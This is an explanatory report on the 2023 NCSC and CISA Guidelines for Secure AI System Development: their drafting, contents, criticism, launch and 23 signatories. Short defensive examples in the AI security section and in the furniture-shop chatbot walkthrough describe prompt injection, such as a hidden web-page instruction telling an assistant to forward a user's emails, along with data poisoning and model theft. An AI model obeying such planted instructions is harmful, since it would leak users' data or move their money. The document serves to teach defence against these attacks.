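# The NCSC and CISA Guidelines for Secure AI System Development: drafting, launch and signatories

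## The two agencies and their earlier guidance, 2022 to early November 2023

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are 20 pages of voluntary advice on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the two published the text on 26 and 27 November 2023 with 21 other government bodies. The 23 signatories come from 18 countries. In its press release for the launch, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the NCSC described the guidelines as the first of their kind to have global agreement. The two agencies have disclosed little about how they wrote the guidelines, but many of the ideas and more than half of the eventual signatories already appear in the agencies' earlier public guidance.

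### The NCSC and CISA

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The UK government formed it in 2016 from several existing bodies. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, these were GCHQ's information-assurance group, a GCHQ unit that assessed cyber threats for government departments, the computer emergency response team CERT UK, and the cyber functions of the centre that protected national infrastructure.

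The NCSC gives technical advice and helps organisations through serious attacks, but it does not regulate them. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU setting out how they will work* explains that a company that has suffered a breach can tell the NCSC in confidence, and the NCSC will not inform the ICO without the company's consent. Similarly, Ofcom enforces the security rules in telecoms, and under the *Joint statement from Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre* the NCSC supplies expertise but has no formal role in Ofcom's procedures.

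CISA does much the same job in the United States, as ITPro observed in *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*, but it sits in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rather than an intelligence agency. Congress established it in 2018, and its role goes beyond giving advice. At an April 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023), a senior member listed mandatory reporting of cyber incidents among the powers Congress had since given it. None of that authority extends to the AI guidelines, which are not binding, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*. The firm cautioned American companies, however, that many US laws require "reasonable" security without defining it, and that a regulator enforcing such a law might use the guidelines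 to define it.

### AI security and AI safety

AI safety is the broader and looser term. It covers harm that AI systems might do to people, by accident or through misuse, including catastrophes. A chatbot that explains to a user how to build a weapon is a safety problem. AI security, as the guidelines treat it, means protecting an AI system from people who want to manipulate it, disable it or steal from it, for example by tricking a chatbot into handing over a customer's records.

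CISA's roadmap for AI (2023) groups three activities under "AI security": using AI for cyber defence, protecting AI-enabled systems, and countering attackers who use AI. The guidelines are about the second of these.

Some of the attacks in question work only on machine learning, the kind of AI that finds its own rules in data. The usual name for them is adversarial machine learning, and three examples give the idea:

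- **Data poisoning.** A spammer slips junk messages, labelled as genuine mail, into the data from which a spam filter learns. The filter then lets similar junk through.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone hides a line of text in a web page telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's emails. A user asks an assistant to summarise the page, and the assistant follows the planted instruction.
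- **Model theft.** An intruder copies the file of numerical weights that makes up a company's model, and can then run the model at will.

### Secure by design, secure by default and co-sealing

Both agencies already had a general approach to insecure software before they applied it to AI. In April 2023 CISA and nine partner agencies set it out in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, often called the "Secure by Design" paper. A product is secure by design if its maker has built it to give reasonable protection against attackers who try to reach devices, data or connected infrastructure. The maker treats customers' security as a business goal before development starts and takes responsibility for how secure those customers are. Secure by default is a narrower idea about settings. The product is secure out of the box at no extra charge, and a customer who wants a riskier configuration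 has to choose it. The agencies compared this to seatbelts, which come with every new car. For example, the product has no universal default password, and multi-factor authentication is on unless administrators switch it off.

The agencies acknowledged that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop. They argued that a small set of root causes accounts for a large share of flaws, so a manufacturer that removes one of these causes saves every customer from applying many patches.

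The ten agencies also used a form of publication that was later copied for the AI guidelines. CISA led the writing, and the others "co-sealed" the text, adding their names and seals to endorse it. CISA's releases use the term without defining it. A seal creates no legal duty and is weak evidence of authorship. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency and a co-sealer, wrote that CISA had authored the paper's second edition in collaboration with the rest. In remarks that CISA published, a vice president of the Korea Internet & Security Agency spoke of "reviewing" the guide and learning from it how other agencies saw things, while the Organization of American States spoke of contributing its experience. Some co-sealers evidently did more than others, but the cover page doesn't show which.

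### From the 2022 principles to the October 2023 revision

The NCSC published its *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022, fifteen months before the guidelines. The principles are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component. Staff arrived at them by "red teaming" a generic machine-learning workflow, which means going through it as an attacker would. They arranged the principles by stage, from decisions made before development, through development, deployment and operation, to the system's retirement. For each principle, they explained why it matters, what it should achieve and how a team might apply it. They left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, because it is developed differently.

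The NCSC warned that complete security is never possible and that many of the defences in academic papers are imperfect or untested outside research. Much of its advice therefore concerned the system around the model. It advised designers to assume that the model may fail, work out what would happen if its error rate suddenly jumped, and limit the damage with ordinary rule-based controls.

The NCSC also asked developers to think about what they publish. If a company adapts a well-known open-source model, an attacker can practise on the original and then use the same attack against the company's version. The NCSC accepted that shared research improves security for everyone, and it left each organisation to weigh that benefit against the risk. A machine-learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles pointed in a good direction but were "vague" on detail. That assessment seems fair,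 although the NCSC had said at the outset that the principles were neither a checklist nor a way to grade systems.

Ten agencies from seven countries published the "Secure by Design" paper in April 2023: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands. In the paper, which did not mention AI, they asked manufacturers to accept three principles: own the security outcomes of customers, be radically transparent, and put senior executives in charge of security.

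Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, made the connection two months later in a speech at the Chatham House think tank. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) dates the speech to 14 June. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023) recalled that during the internet boom of the 1990s, people assumed users would behave well and gave little thought to security. Attackers still exploit weaknesses from that time. She argued that AI developers were in danger of repeating the mistake because security tends to come second when development moves fast. She said nobody should count on adding security later or leave individual users to carry the risk alone, and she called security an "essential pre-requisite" for AI that is safe, ethical and reliable.

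She based her argument on the analogy with the internet and described no actual attack on an AI system, but she outlined two risks. Attackers can manipulate training data so that certain inputs produce behaviour the developer never intended, and employees may paste confidential material into a chatbot. She also complained that "dystopian hype" about AI could distract people from practical steps.

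Cameron said only that the NCSC would go "much further" than its existing advice, and did not announce an international document. When the guidelines came out, the NCSC presented them as an answer to the problem she had raised. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC's launch blog post by Claire W, repeated almost word for word Cameron's remark about security coming second when the pace is high.

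In August 2023, CISA made its case in a blog post by Christine Lai, its AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Edwards (2023) reported on the post on 21 August in *CISA's Christine Lai, Jonathan Spring*. Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software, and that its engineers had been skipping practices that other software engineers take for granted, such as assigning public identifiers to known vulnerabilities and keeping an inventory of components.

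They accepted that AI has some problems of its own. An attacker can craft an input that makes a car misread the road or hides an object from a security camera. But an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer it runs on, so special defences for the model matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. In a blog post, the NCSC described two cases that support this view, since in both an attacker needed no knowledge of how a model works. In December 2022 someone uploaded malicious files to a public code library, disguised as part of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. In March 2023 researchers found a fault in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, that let a remote attacker read any file on the machine running it.

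By October the "Secure by Design" paper took the same view. CISA had collected comments on the April version from hundreds of people and organisations, and had asked hackers at the DEF CON conference to mark it up, according to Cyber Daily's *CISA and international agencies release updated secure-by-design white paper* (2023). The revised edition is long but has only one paragraph on AI, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre reproduces in its copy. In it, the agencies wrote that the paper also applies to manufacturers of AI systems and models, and that some practices might need adapting for AI but the three principles apply to all AI. The paragraph contains no advice on poisoned data or stolen models.

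The list of names had grown more than the text on AI. Eight newcomers raised the number of bodies from ten to eighteen:

| | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies named, including CISA | 10 | 18 |
| Countries | 7 | 13, plus a regional network |
| Newcomers | n/a | Czech Republic, Israel, Japan (two bodies), Norway, Singapore, South Korea, and the Organization of American States' network of incident-response teams |
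| On AI | Nothing | Applies to makers of AI systems and models |

Press counts differ slightly. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) gives a figure of 13 other governments, which is correct only if the regional network counts as a government. Six weeks later, thirteen of the eighteen bodies signed the AI guidelines, so CISA and the NCSC could build on an existing coalition.

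### Policy events, July to November 2023

Most of the political commitments on AI made during this period covered security as one item among several. The first came in July 2023, when leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which the administration updated in September as more companies joined. According to CISA's summary, the companies promised to ensure products are safe before release, build systems that put security first, and earn the public's trust.

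The G7 was working on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through its Hiroshima AI Process. Claire W said the guidelines complemented that code and dealt specifically and in depth with cybersecurity.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It contains the sentence "AI must be safe and secure", and it gave DHS, CISA's parent department, several tasks. The tasks listed in *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) include protecting US networks and critical infrastructure and promoting AI safety standards worldwide. The international task gave CISA a reason to work with foreign agencies on AI, and CISA cited that task when it announced the guidelines.

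Two days after the signing, the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* lists cybersecurity as one of three areas of risk in the declaration, with biotechnology and disinformation. Alongside those two, cybersecurity seems to mean a field where AI could do damage, rather than the security of AI systems themselves. Claire W wrote that the summit had stressed a secure-by-design approach to AI, but her agency had a secure-by-design document to launch, so others may not have shared her emphasis.

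CISA's roadmap followed on 14 November, according to the agency's release (Davis Wright Tremaine gives 9 November). The roadmap, since archived, covers the whole agency and has five lines of effort, which range from using AI in cyber defence to hiring people who understand it. In it, CISA promised to bring AI into its Secure by Design programme and to write guidance on acquiring, developing and operating secure AI systems. Under objective 4.5, it agreed to "co-develop and co-seal" guidance on AI security with other federal agencies and international partners. The guidelines appeared less than two weeks later with the names of 23 agencies from 18 countries on them. The agencies could hardly have written and cleared a joint text in that time, so the drafting was probably well advanced when CISA listed it as a plan.

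## How the guidelines were drafted and what they ask

### The record of authorship

The agencies gave slightly different accounts of who led the work. The NCSC's launch release called the guidelines "UK-led" and described CISA as its partner in developing them. In CISA's release, Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, described a collaboration "led by CISA and NCSC", and the NCSC's release included the same remark. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* quotes her as calling the work "co-developed by the UK NCSC and CISA". Its quotation also has "evolution" instead of "revolution" and "cross-border collaboration" instead of "international partnership". The magazine was probably using another draft of her statement rather than misquoting her.

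The NSA (2023) wrote that the NCSC and CISA had "co-authored" the text with the NSA and other partners. In CyberScoop's *US and UK release guidelines for secure AI development*, Elias Groll credited 21 agencies with authorship, which is the number of partners without the NCSC and CISA. The document has a Crown copyright notice, which marks British government works, and the NCSC's contact details on the back. The NCSC therefore probably kept the master text, with CISA as its main co-author, but this is an inference because neither agency has disclosed who wrote which part.

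No timetable, consultation record or list of drafters for the guidelines has been found. The NCSC promised a blog post from officials who had worked on the text, but only Claire W of the NCSC's Cyber Policy team signed the post that followed. That makes Claire W the closest to a named drafter. Claire W explained the guidelines' purpose and intended readers but not how or when the agencies wrote them, and invited feedback only on the finished version.

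According to The Record's *AI systems 'subject to new types of vulnerabilities'* (2023), the agencies composed the guidance "on the heels of" the AI Safety Summit, which ended on 2 November. A footnote in the guidelines cites President Biden's executive order of 30 October, so the drafters were still editing within a month of publication. The reading list also mistakenly repeats the description of an ISO standard on AI life cycles under an unrelated NIST paper on adversarial machine learning. This suggests the guidelines were finished in a hurry, but it doesn't show when drafting began.

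### The contributors and the changing list

The agencies thanked a number of outside organisations that "contributed to the development" of the text. Seventeen appear in the FBI-hosted copy of the NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*:

| Kind | Contributors |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Imbue, Inflection, OpenAI |
| Other technology firms | Databricks, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Scale AI |
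| Universities and institutes | Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford Center for AI Safety, Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance |

The grouping is loose, since Google, Microsoft and IBM also develop models. All but two of the seventeen contributors are American, and the other two, the Alan Turing Institute and Google DeepMind, are in London. The government signatories come from more countries. The agencies did not record what any contributor supplied, so a contributor might have written a passage or only commented on a draft.

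Only government bodies endorsed and co-sealed the guidelines, although some of the press reported that contributors had too. Computer Weekly listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that had "endorsed and co-sealed" them.

Amazon is missing from the surviving copies, but Alexandra Brodie, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, counted 19 contributing organisations and named Amazon as one. MSSP Alert's *DHS's CISA and UK's NCSC Release Joint Guidelines* and the security company ReversingLabs also give a total of 19 and name Amazon. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines* and Silicon Republic include Amazon too. So many independent reports are very unlikely to contain the same error. Most likely an early version listed 19 organisations and the agencies later removed Amazon, but no copy of that version has been found. Adding Amazon to the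 seventeen makes only eighteen, so one organisation remains unidentified.

The American Hospital Association's copy of the NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), on a page dated 29 November, has the same seventeen names as the FBI's copy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy (2023) has sixteen, without Inflection. The Australian page gives 27 November as both its publication date and its last update, which would make its copy the older of the two, but websites do not always change the date for a small edit, so the order of the versions is uncertain. Neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have explained the differences.

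### Where the text came from

The drafters wrote that the guidelines align closely with the NCSC's advice on secure development and with the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They took the three priorities in the introduction from the "Secure by Design" paper. They referred readers to the NCSC's 2022 machine-learning principles for advice on choosing a model, and put those principles first in the reading list. However, they widened the scope to every type of machine learning, including reinforcement learning.

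The agencies probably took their definition of "provider" from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, directly or through a later text, though they did not adopt the Act's legal duties. A footnote in the guidelines defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The proposal used almost the same wording, adding that it made no difference whether the provider charged for the system. The agencies did not credit the Commission, but another footnote cites a paper by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, on how the Act fits AI supply chains.

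The reading list and footnotes also include work from several of the partner countries. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has three entries, on attacks against machine learning, large language models and criteria for AI cloud services. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, appears twice, and there is an introductory blog post from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. A footnote cites a Japanese economy ministry guide to listing software components. There is also work from three contributing companies, with one security-testing tool from IBM, two from Microsoft and a Google research paper on technical debt in machine learning. Each body may have sent in its own publications, but the drafters could easily have found them all themselves.

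### Scope and the provider's responsibility

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning and exclude systems that follow rules written by people. In its launch alert, CISA (2023) stressed that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, "not just frontier models", so they cover a bank's machine-learning fraud detector as well as the largest chatbots. They are aimed mainly at providers, including those that use another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software send requests to another's.

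In the simplest case, a provider builds and maintains a system, and a user types something in and gets an answer. But providers increasingly assemble their products from other companies' models, data and software. A firm that adds someone else's model to its product is itself a user of that model, and usually can't see how its supplier trained or protected it. The NCSC and CISA therefore concluded that the provider of a component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

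The guidelines ask providers to build in protections where they can and to make the most secure setting the default. If a risk remains, the provider should tell downstream users what risk they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component safely. The agencies want AI security risks treated as critical where a breach could cause serious physical harm, stop a business from operating or leak confidential data.

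Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* likens this to the "shared responsibility" model in cloud computing, where the cloud company secures some parts of a service and the customer secures others. The comparison is partly fair, since the agencies also ask providers to state which aspects of security the user is responsible for. But they place more of the responsibility on the provider, as Paul Brucciani, an adviser at the security firm WithSecure, remarked to Silicon Republic. Brodie advised that providers are not legally liable for ignoring the guidelines unless they have promised customers in a contract that they will comply.

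### The four stages

The agencies arranged their advice under 17 headings in four stages:

| Stage | Headings |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise staff awareness of threats and risks; model the threats to your system; design your system for security as well as functionality and performance; consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model |
| Secure development | Secure your supply chain; identify, track and protect your assets; document your data, models and prompts; manage your technical debt |
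| Secure deployment | Secure your infrastructure; protect your model continuously; develop incident management procedures; release AI responsibly; make it easy for users to do the right things |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor your system's behaviour; monitor your system's inputs; follow a secure by design approach to updates; collect and share lessons learned |

Most of the advice is written as present-tense statements about a well-run organisation ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models"), so a team can check which ones are true of it. Suppose an online furniture shop rents a language model from an AI company through an API to run a chatbot that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop is a user of that model, but it is also a provider because it offers the chatbot under its own name.

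At the design stage, the shop's managers learn about the threats and its developers get training in secure coding. The team then works out what would happen to customers, the business and wider society if an attacker took control of the chatbot or it behaved unexpectedly, and writes down its decisions. The obvious dangers are that someone gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's address or pay out money.

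The shop next asks whether the job needs AI at all. If it does, the shop examines the AI company's security before signing up and controls what customer data leaves its systems. It restricts what the chatbot can do and gives it access to as little as possible, perhaps only the logged-in customer's orders. These limits matter because, as The Record recalled, the NCSC had warned in August 2023 that a language model may be inherently unable to distinguish instructions from the data it is working on. A customer could disguise an instruction to issue a refund as a complaint. The agencies suggest fail-safes outside the model. For the shop, that could be a few lines of ordinary code that send any refund over £50 to a member of staff.

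The guidelines also treat the choice of model as part of design. They ask developers to consider how complex a model they need, where the model and its training data came from, and whether anyone can explain its outputs. The agencies note that a simpler model may be easier to interpret than a large one.

During development, the shop holds its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software. It also has an alternative ready for any essential service, such as enough staff to answer the phones, in case a supplier falls short. A small shop has little power to impose terms on a large AI company, though, which is one reason the agencies want component providers to accept responsibility without being pushed. Resilient Cyber raises a related difficulty with open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers are not suppliers and owe the shop nothing. The shop therefore has to check such components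 itself.

The shop also keeps a list of what an attacker might want, including prompts, customer feedback and chat logs. Customers may type card numbers into the chat, so the shop treats its logs as sensitive data, as the agencies advise. The team documents the hidden instructions it gives the chatbot, the sources of any data used to adapt the model and the ways the system might fail. It makes sure it can restore a clean version after an attack. It also tracks its "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI projects to have a lot of this debt because developers work fast and there are few established standards.

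To secure its infrastructure for deployment, the shop first limits who can reach its APIs and data, and keeps sensitive code and data in separate environments. An attacker may be able to copy a model, or recover some of its training data, by stealing its weights or by sending the model many questions. The shop doesn't hold the weights, so the AI company has to guard them, but the shop controls the chat window and can watch there for suspicious patterns of questions. The AI company would also publish cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, with any model files it shared, so that recipients could tell whether someone had altered them.

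Before launch, the shop prepares a plan for incidents, trains the people who will respond, and stores essential records in offline backups. It releases the chatbot only after a security evaluation, such as having testers attack it, and tells customers about its known limitations. It also tells them whether staff will read their chats and whether anyone will use the chats to retrain a model. Ideally, the most secure setting should be the only one. If customers need audit logs to investigate an incident, their provider should supply the logs at no extra charge.

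Once the chatbot is running, the shop monitors its answers for sudden and gradual changes, and logs what customers type as far as privacy law permits. If the AI company changes its model, the chatbot may behave differently even if the shop has not changed its own code. The agencies therefore want providers to test major changes as they would a new version, and to help users adapt, for example by letting them try the new model early. The shop should also let security researchers look for flaws and report them, and share what it learns with others.

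### What the guidelines leave out

The agencies place tests of safety and fairness outside the guidelines' scope, in a parenthesis under "Release AI responsibly". A furniture retailer's chatbot could invent a returns policy, or offer men better discounts than women, even if its provider had followed every security recommendation. The agencies assume that providers will also test for safety and fairness, but do not describe those tests.

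The guidelines contain no advice on bias in models or on ways for consumers to identify AI-generated material, although Kevin Surace, chair of the security company Token, told SiliconANGLE that they address both. They do overlap somewhat with AI safety. Providers are supposed to prevent malicious use of their systems, which many people would call a safety matter, and the reading list includes a paper on catastrophic AI risks.

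### The criticism that the advice is generic

Several early readers thought the agencies had mostly repeated what security teams already knew. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) calls the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" and "the barest of outlines", but recommends them as a useful read. CyberScoop called them "thin on technical detail". TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* quotes Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, who found them "pretty vague" about practical actions. In the same article, Chris Hughes of Endor Labs, who was also a CISA fellow, said they would help organisations new to AI but not those that already have decent security. He thought the larger problem was that suppliers are free to ignore them.

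By a rough count, eleven of the seventeen headings would suit a guide to any kind of software. The agencies acknowledged the overlap. They asked readers to use the guidelines alongside established security practice, and they regarded AI's new weaknesses as additions to the usual ones. Lai and Spring had already argued for repeating the basics. One of their examples was that software which opens a model file should guard against malicious code inside it. The guidelines similarly advise developers to treat imported models as untrusted code and to scan and isolate them.

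Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, took the opposite view to Thacker's in NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023). Anley said the agencies had defined specific actions, and that his firm was finding the problems they described in real systems, including poisoned data, leaked training data and attackers running their own code. NCC Group sells security testing, so it gains from more interest in the subject, but it also sees many other companies' systems.

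Chaitanya Belwal, a senior director at the security firm Tanium, made a weaker complaint. He told ReversingLabs that the agencies should have addressed whether developers can explain a model's decisions. The guidelines do list this as a factor in choosing a model, though they offer no method for measuring it.

The critics have a stronger case when they say the guidelines lack detail. On a single page, the guidelines call for "appropriate" controls, checks and restrictions without explaining how a developer would know when these are good enough. A furniture shop with a competent security team would still learn that it should keep old versions of its chatbot's prompts and retest the chatbot when its supplier changes the model. But the guidelines wouldn't help it decide whether £50 is a sensible limit for refunds, or how many attacks the chatbot should withstand before launch.

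## Publication, launch event and signatories, 26 to 28 November 2023

### The release, from Sunday to Tuesday

CISA announced the guidelines first, in an alert on Sunday 26 November. It presented them as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July, and referred readers to its own AI roadmap, published twelve days earlier. Satter and Bartz covered the story for Reuters from Washington the same day, and called the agreement non-binding and its recommendations mostly general.

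The NCSC's release followed on Monday 27 November, so news reports use both dates. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote on Monday that the agencies had released the guidelines "yesterday". Neither agency has explained the difference, but time zones may account for it. If both published at midnight in London, it was still seven o'clock on Sunday evening in Washington.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and the NSA also announced the guidelines on Monday. The department's statement, which the blogger Dissent (2023) reposted in *DHS/CISA and UK NCSC Release Joint Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, said that CISA and the NCSC had released them "today".

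The NCSC quoted four people in its release: NCSC chief executive Lindy Cameron, CISA director Jen Easterly, UK science and technology secretary Michelle Donelan and US homeland security secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. It quoted nobody from the other 16 countries. Later that day it published the blog post by Claire W, who promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly. The agencies marked the guidelines TLP:CLEAR, the Traffic Light Protocol label for security information that anyone may share. Several signatories put copies on their websites.

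New Zealand and Japan issued notices dated Tuesday 28 November. Either agency could have published while it was still Monday in London, because Tuesday began in New Zealand at 11 a.m. on Monday London time and in Japan at 3 p.m.

### The launch event

In its Monday release, the NCSC said it would officially launch the guidelines at an event that afternoon. It expected 100 "key industry, government and international partners" to attend and planned a panel discussion on the shared challenge of securing AI, with panellists from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and the cyber security agencies of the UK, the US, Canada and Germany. The NCSC didn't name the speakers or the venue.

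Much less information is available from after the event. The fullest report, Valero de Urquía's *US, UK and 16 other countries sign AI security agreement* (2023) in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine, gives the location as London and the attendance as more than 100. Techopedia also gives London as the location. Sims, in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI-focused security*, wrote that the 100 partners "gathered" for the discussion, but the article is the NCSC's release lightly reworded in the past tense, so it adds little evidence.

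Valero de Urquía and Techopedia both quote Cameron as speaking at the launch. Her words in both articles closely match the written statement the NCSC had issued beforehand. She may have repeated the statement on stage, or the writers may have taken it from the release. The 27 November entry in the timeline of the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) records the publication but not the launch event.

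The event very probably took place in London with about 100 guests. No recording, transcript or list of speakers has been found, so the details of the panel discussion are unknown, as is whether Microsoft's representative gave a view on following the guidelines.

### The 23 signatories

The guidelines list the signatories near the front, in a table arranged by country with a short description of each body.

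| Country | Signatory | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Cyber centre within a signals intelligence agency |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CCCS) | Cyber centre within a signals intelligence agency |
| Chile | Government CSIRT | Incident-response team |
| Czech Republic | National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NUKIB) | Civilian cyber agency |
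| Estonia | Information System Authority (RIA) | Civilian IT and cyber agency |
| | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-EE) | Cyber centre within RIA |
| France | French Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | Civilian cyber agency |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Civilian cyber agency |
| Israel | National Cyber Directorate (INCD) | Civilian cyber agency |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | Civilian cyber agency |
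| Japan | National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC) | Civilian cyber agency |
| | Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy, Cabinet Office | Science policy office |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | Cyber centre within a signals intelligence agency |
| Nigeria | National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) | IT development agency |
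| Norway | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NO) | Civilian cyber centre |
| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Government ministry |
| | NASK National Research Institute | Research institute |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Civilian cyber agency |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service (NIS) | Intelligence service |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), joint lead | Cyber centre within a signals intelligence agency |
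| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), joint lead | Civilian cyber agency |
| | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence agency |
| | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Federal police and domestic intelligence |

About half of the 23 signatories are civilian bodies whose main work is cyber security. Six are intelligence agencies or parts of them. In the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the national cyber centre belongs to the signals intelligence agency. The United States has separate agencies for cyber security and signals intelligence, so CISA and the NSA signed separately. South Korea signed through the NIS, its main intelligence service, although the civilian Korea Internet & Security Agency had co-sealed the October "Secure by Design" paper.

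NASK is a research institute, but it also runs CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams. NITDA's job is to develop and regulate information technology in Nigeria, which is much broader than security. The Japanese science secretariat and the Polish ministry are policy offices.

Ten of the 23 signatories had not signed the October paper, and six countries were new: Chile, Estonia, France, Italy, Nigeria and Poland. France and Italy were the only G7 members missing in October, so their signatures allowed the NCSC to advertise the support of the whole G7. The NCSC also advertised support from the Global South, which depended on Chile and Nigeria.

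Agencies from 18 countries agreed on what companies should do, although Satter and Bartz wrote that "the 18 countries agreed". Poland was represented by a research institute, which cannot commit the country to anything, and adding a seal to another agency's guidance is a much smaller step than signing a treaty. However, the NCSC itself used the word "signatories", so it is partly responsible for the grander descriptions in the press.

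### Why the counts differ

Two lead agencies and 21 partners signed the guidelines, for a total of 23 bodies. The NCSC described the partners as "21 other international agencies and ministries", though they include the NSA and the FBI, which are from the US, as is the NCSC's co-lead, CISA. The partners come from 17 countries. The UK is the eighteenth, because the NCSC was the only British body to sign.

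CISA's phrase, "co-sealed by 23 domestic and international cybersecurity organizations", could suggest 23 bodies in addition to CISA, but it includes both leads. Other official figures depend on whom the writer left out:

- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security counted 20 partners besides the NCSC, CISA and itself.
- The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, later referred to 19 international partners. It didn't explain the number, but there are 19 signatories outside the UK and the US.

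The NCSC's release also lists 22 signatories because it mistakenly omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which appears on the partner list in the guidelines and in Claire W's blog post from the same day. The press office may have overlooked the ministry, or the ministry may have confirmed too late for the release. Computerworld Norway's *US, UK, Japan, and other major powers sign AI security accord* gives a total of 22, which may come from this list, and describes all 22 as "law enforcement and intelligence agencies", which is wrong for most of them.

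Some errors got worse as other writers copied them. The NCSC's release omitted the closing bracket after NISC's name, and Sims added it in the wrong place, so Japan's science secretariat appears to be what NISC stands for. Sims also repeated the omission of the Polish ministry, which reduces the apparent total to 21. Claire W's list includes Singapore's agency twice, so counting the lines gives 22 partners instead of 21.

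Computing's *UK cyber intelligence leads international standard on safe AI software development* gives the most misleading count. It mistakes the 21 partner agencies for 21 countries. Because only 18 countries had signed, it concludes that three helped write the guidelines and then "withheld their signatures", and it complains that the NCSC had not identified them. There is no evidence that such countries exist. The article also counts eight EU countries among the signatories, including Norway, which is not in the EU. The correct number is six: the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

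### How the signatories described their part

The NSA called itself a co-author and claimed the largest role of any partner. It issued the guidelines as a Cybersecurity Information Sheet and recommended them for national security systems, the Department of Defense and the companies that supply it. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, wished he could "rewind time" and build security into the internet from the start, and thought AI offered the chance to build it in early. Cameron had made the same comparison at Chatham House in June.

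In a short notice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it was "pleased to join" the NCSC, CISA and the other partners in providing the guidelines. The notice summarised the four stages, largely in the guidelines' own words, and did not mention any Canadian contribution to the text.

New Zealand's NCSC credited the British with leading the work and did not mention CISA. It wrote that it had "joined" agencies from 17 countries to release the guidance, and that 23 agencies, including itself, had endorsed it. Lisa Fong, the deputy director-general in charge, valued the document mainly for helping countries reach a common understanding of the risks and how to reduce them. Her agency also linked the guidelines to interim advice on generative AI that it had written with other departments in July for New Zealand's public servants.

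Japan's NISC announced that it had signed the guidelines, according to a lawyer's summary published by SOFTIC, a Japanese software law foundation. NISC also made a provisional Japanese translation, which is more practical help than most signatories are known to have given. It presented the guidelines as a supplement to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as chair of the G7 that year. NISC has since become the National Cybersecurity Office, and the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) reports that the office has endorsed international guidance on AI supply chains.

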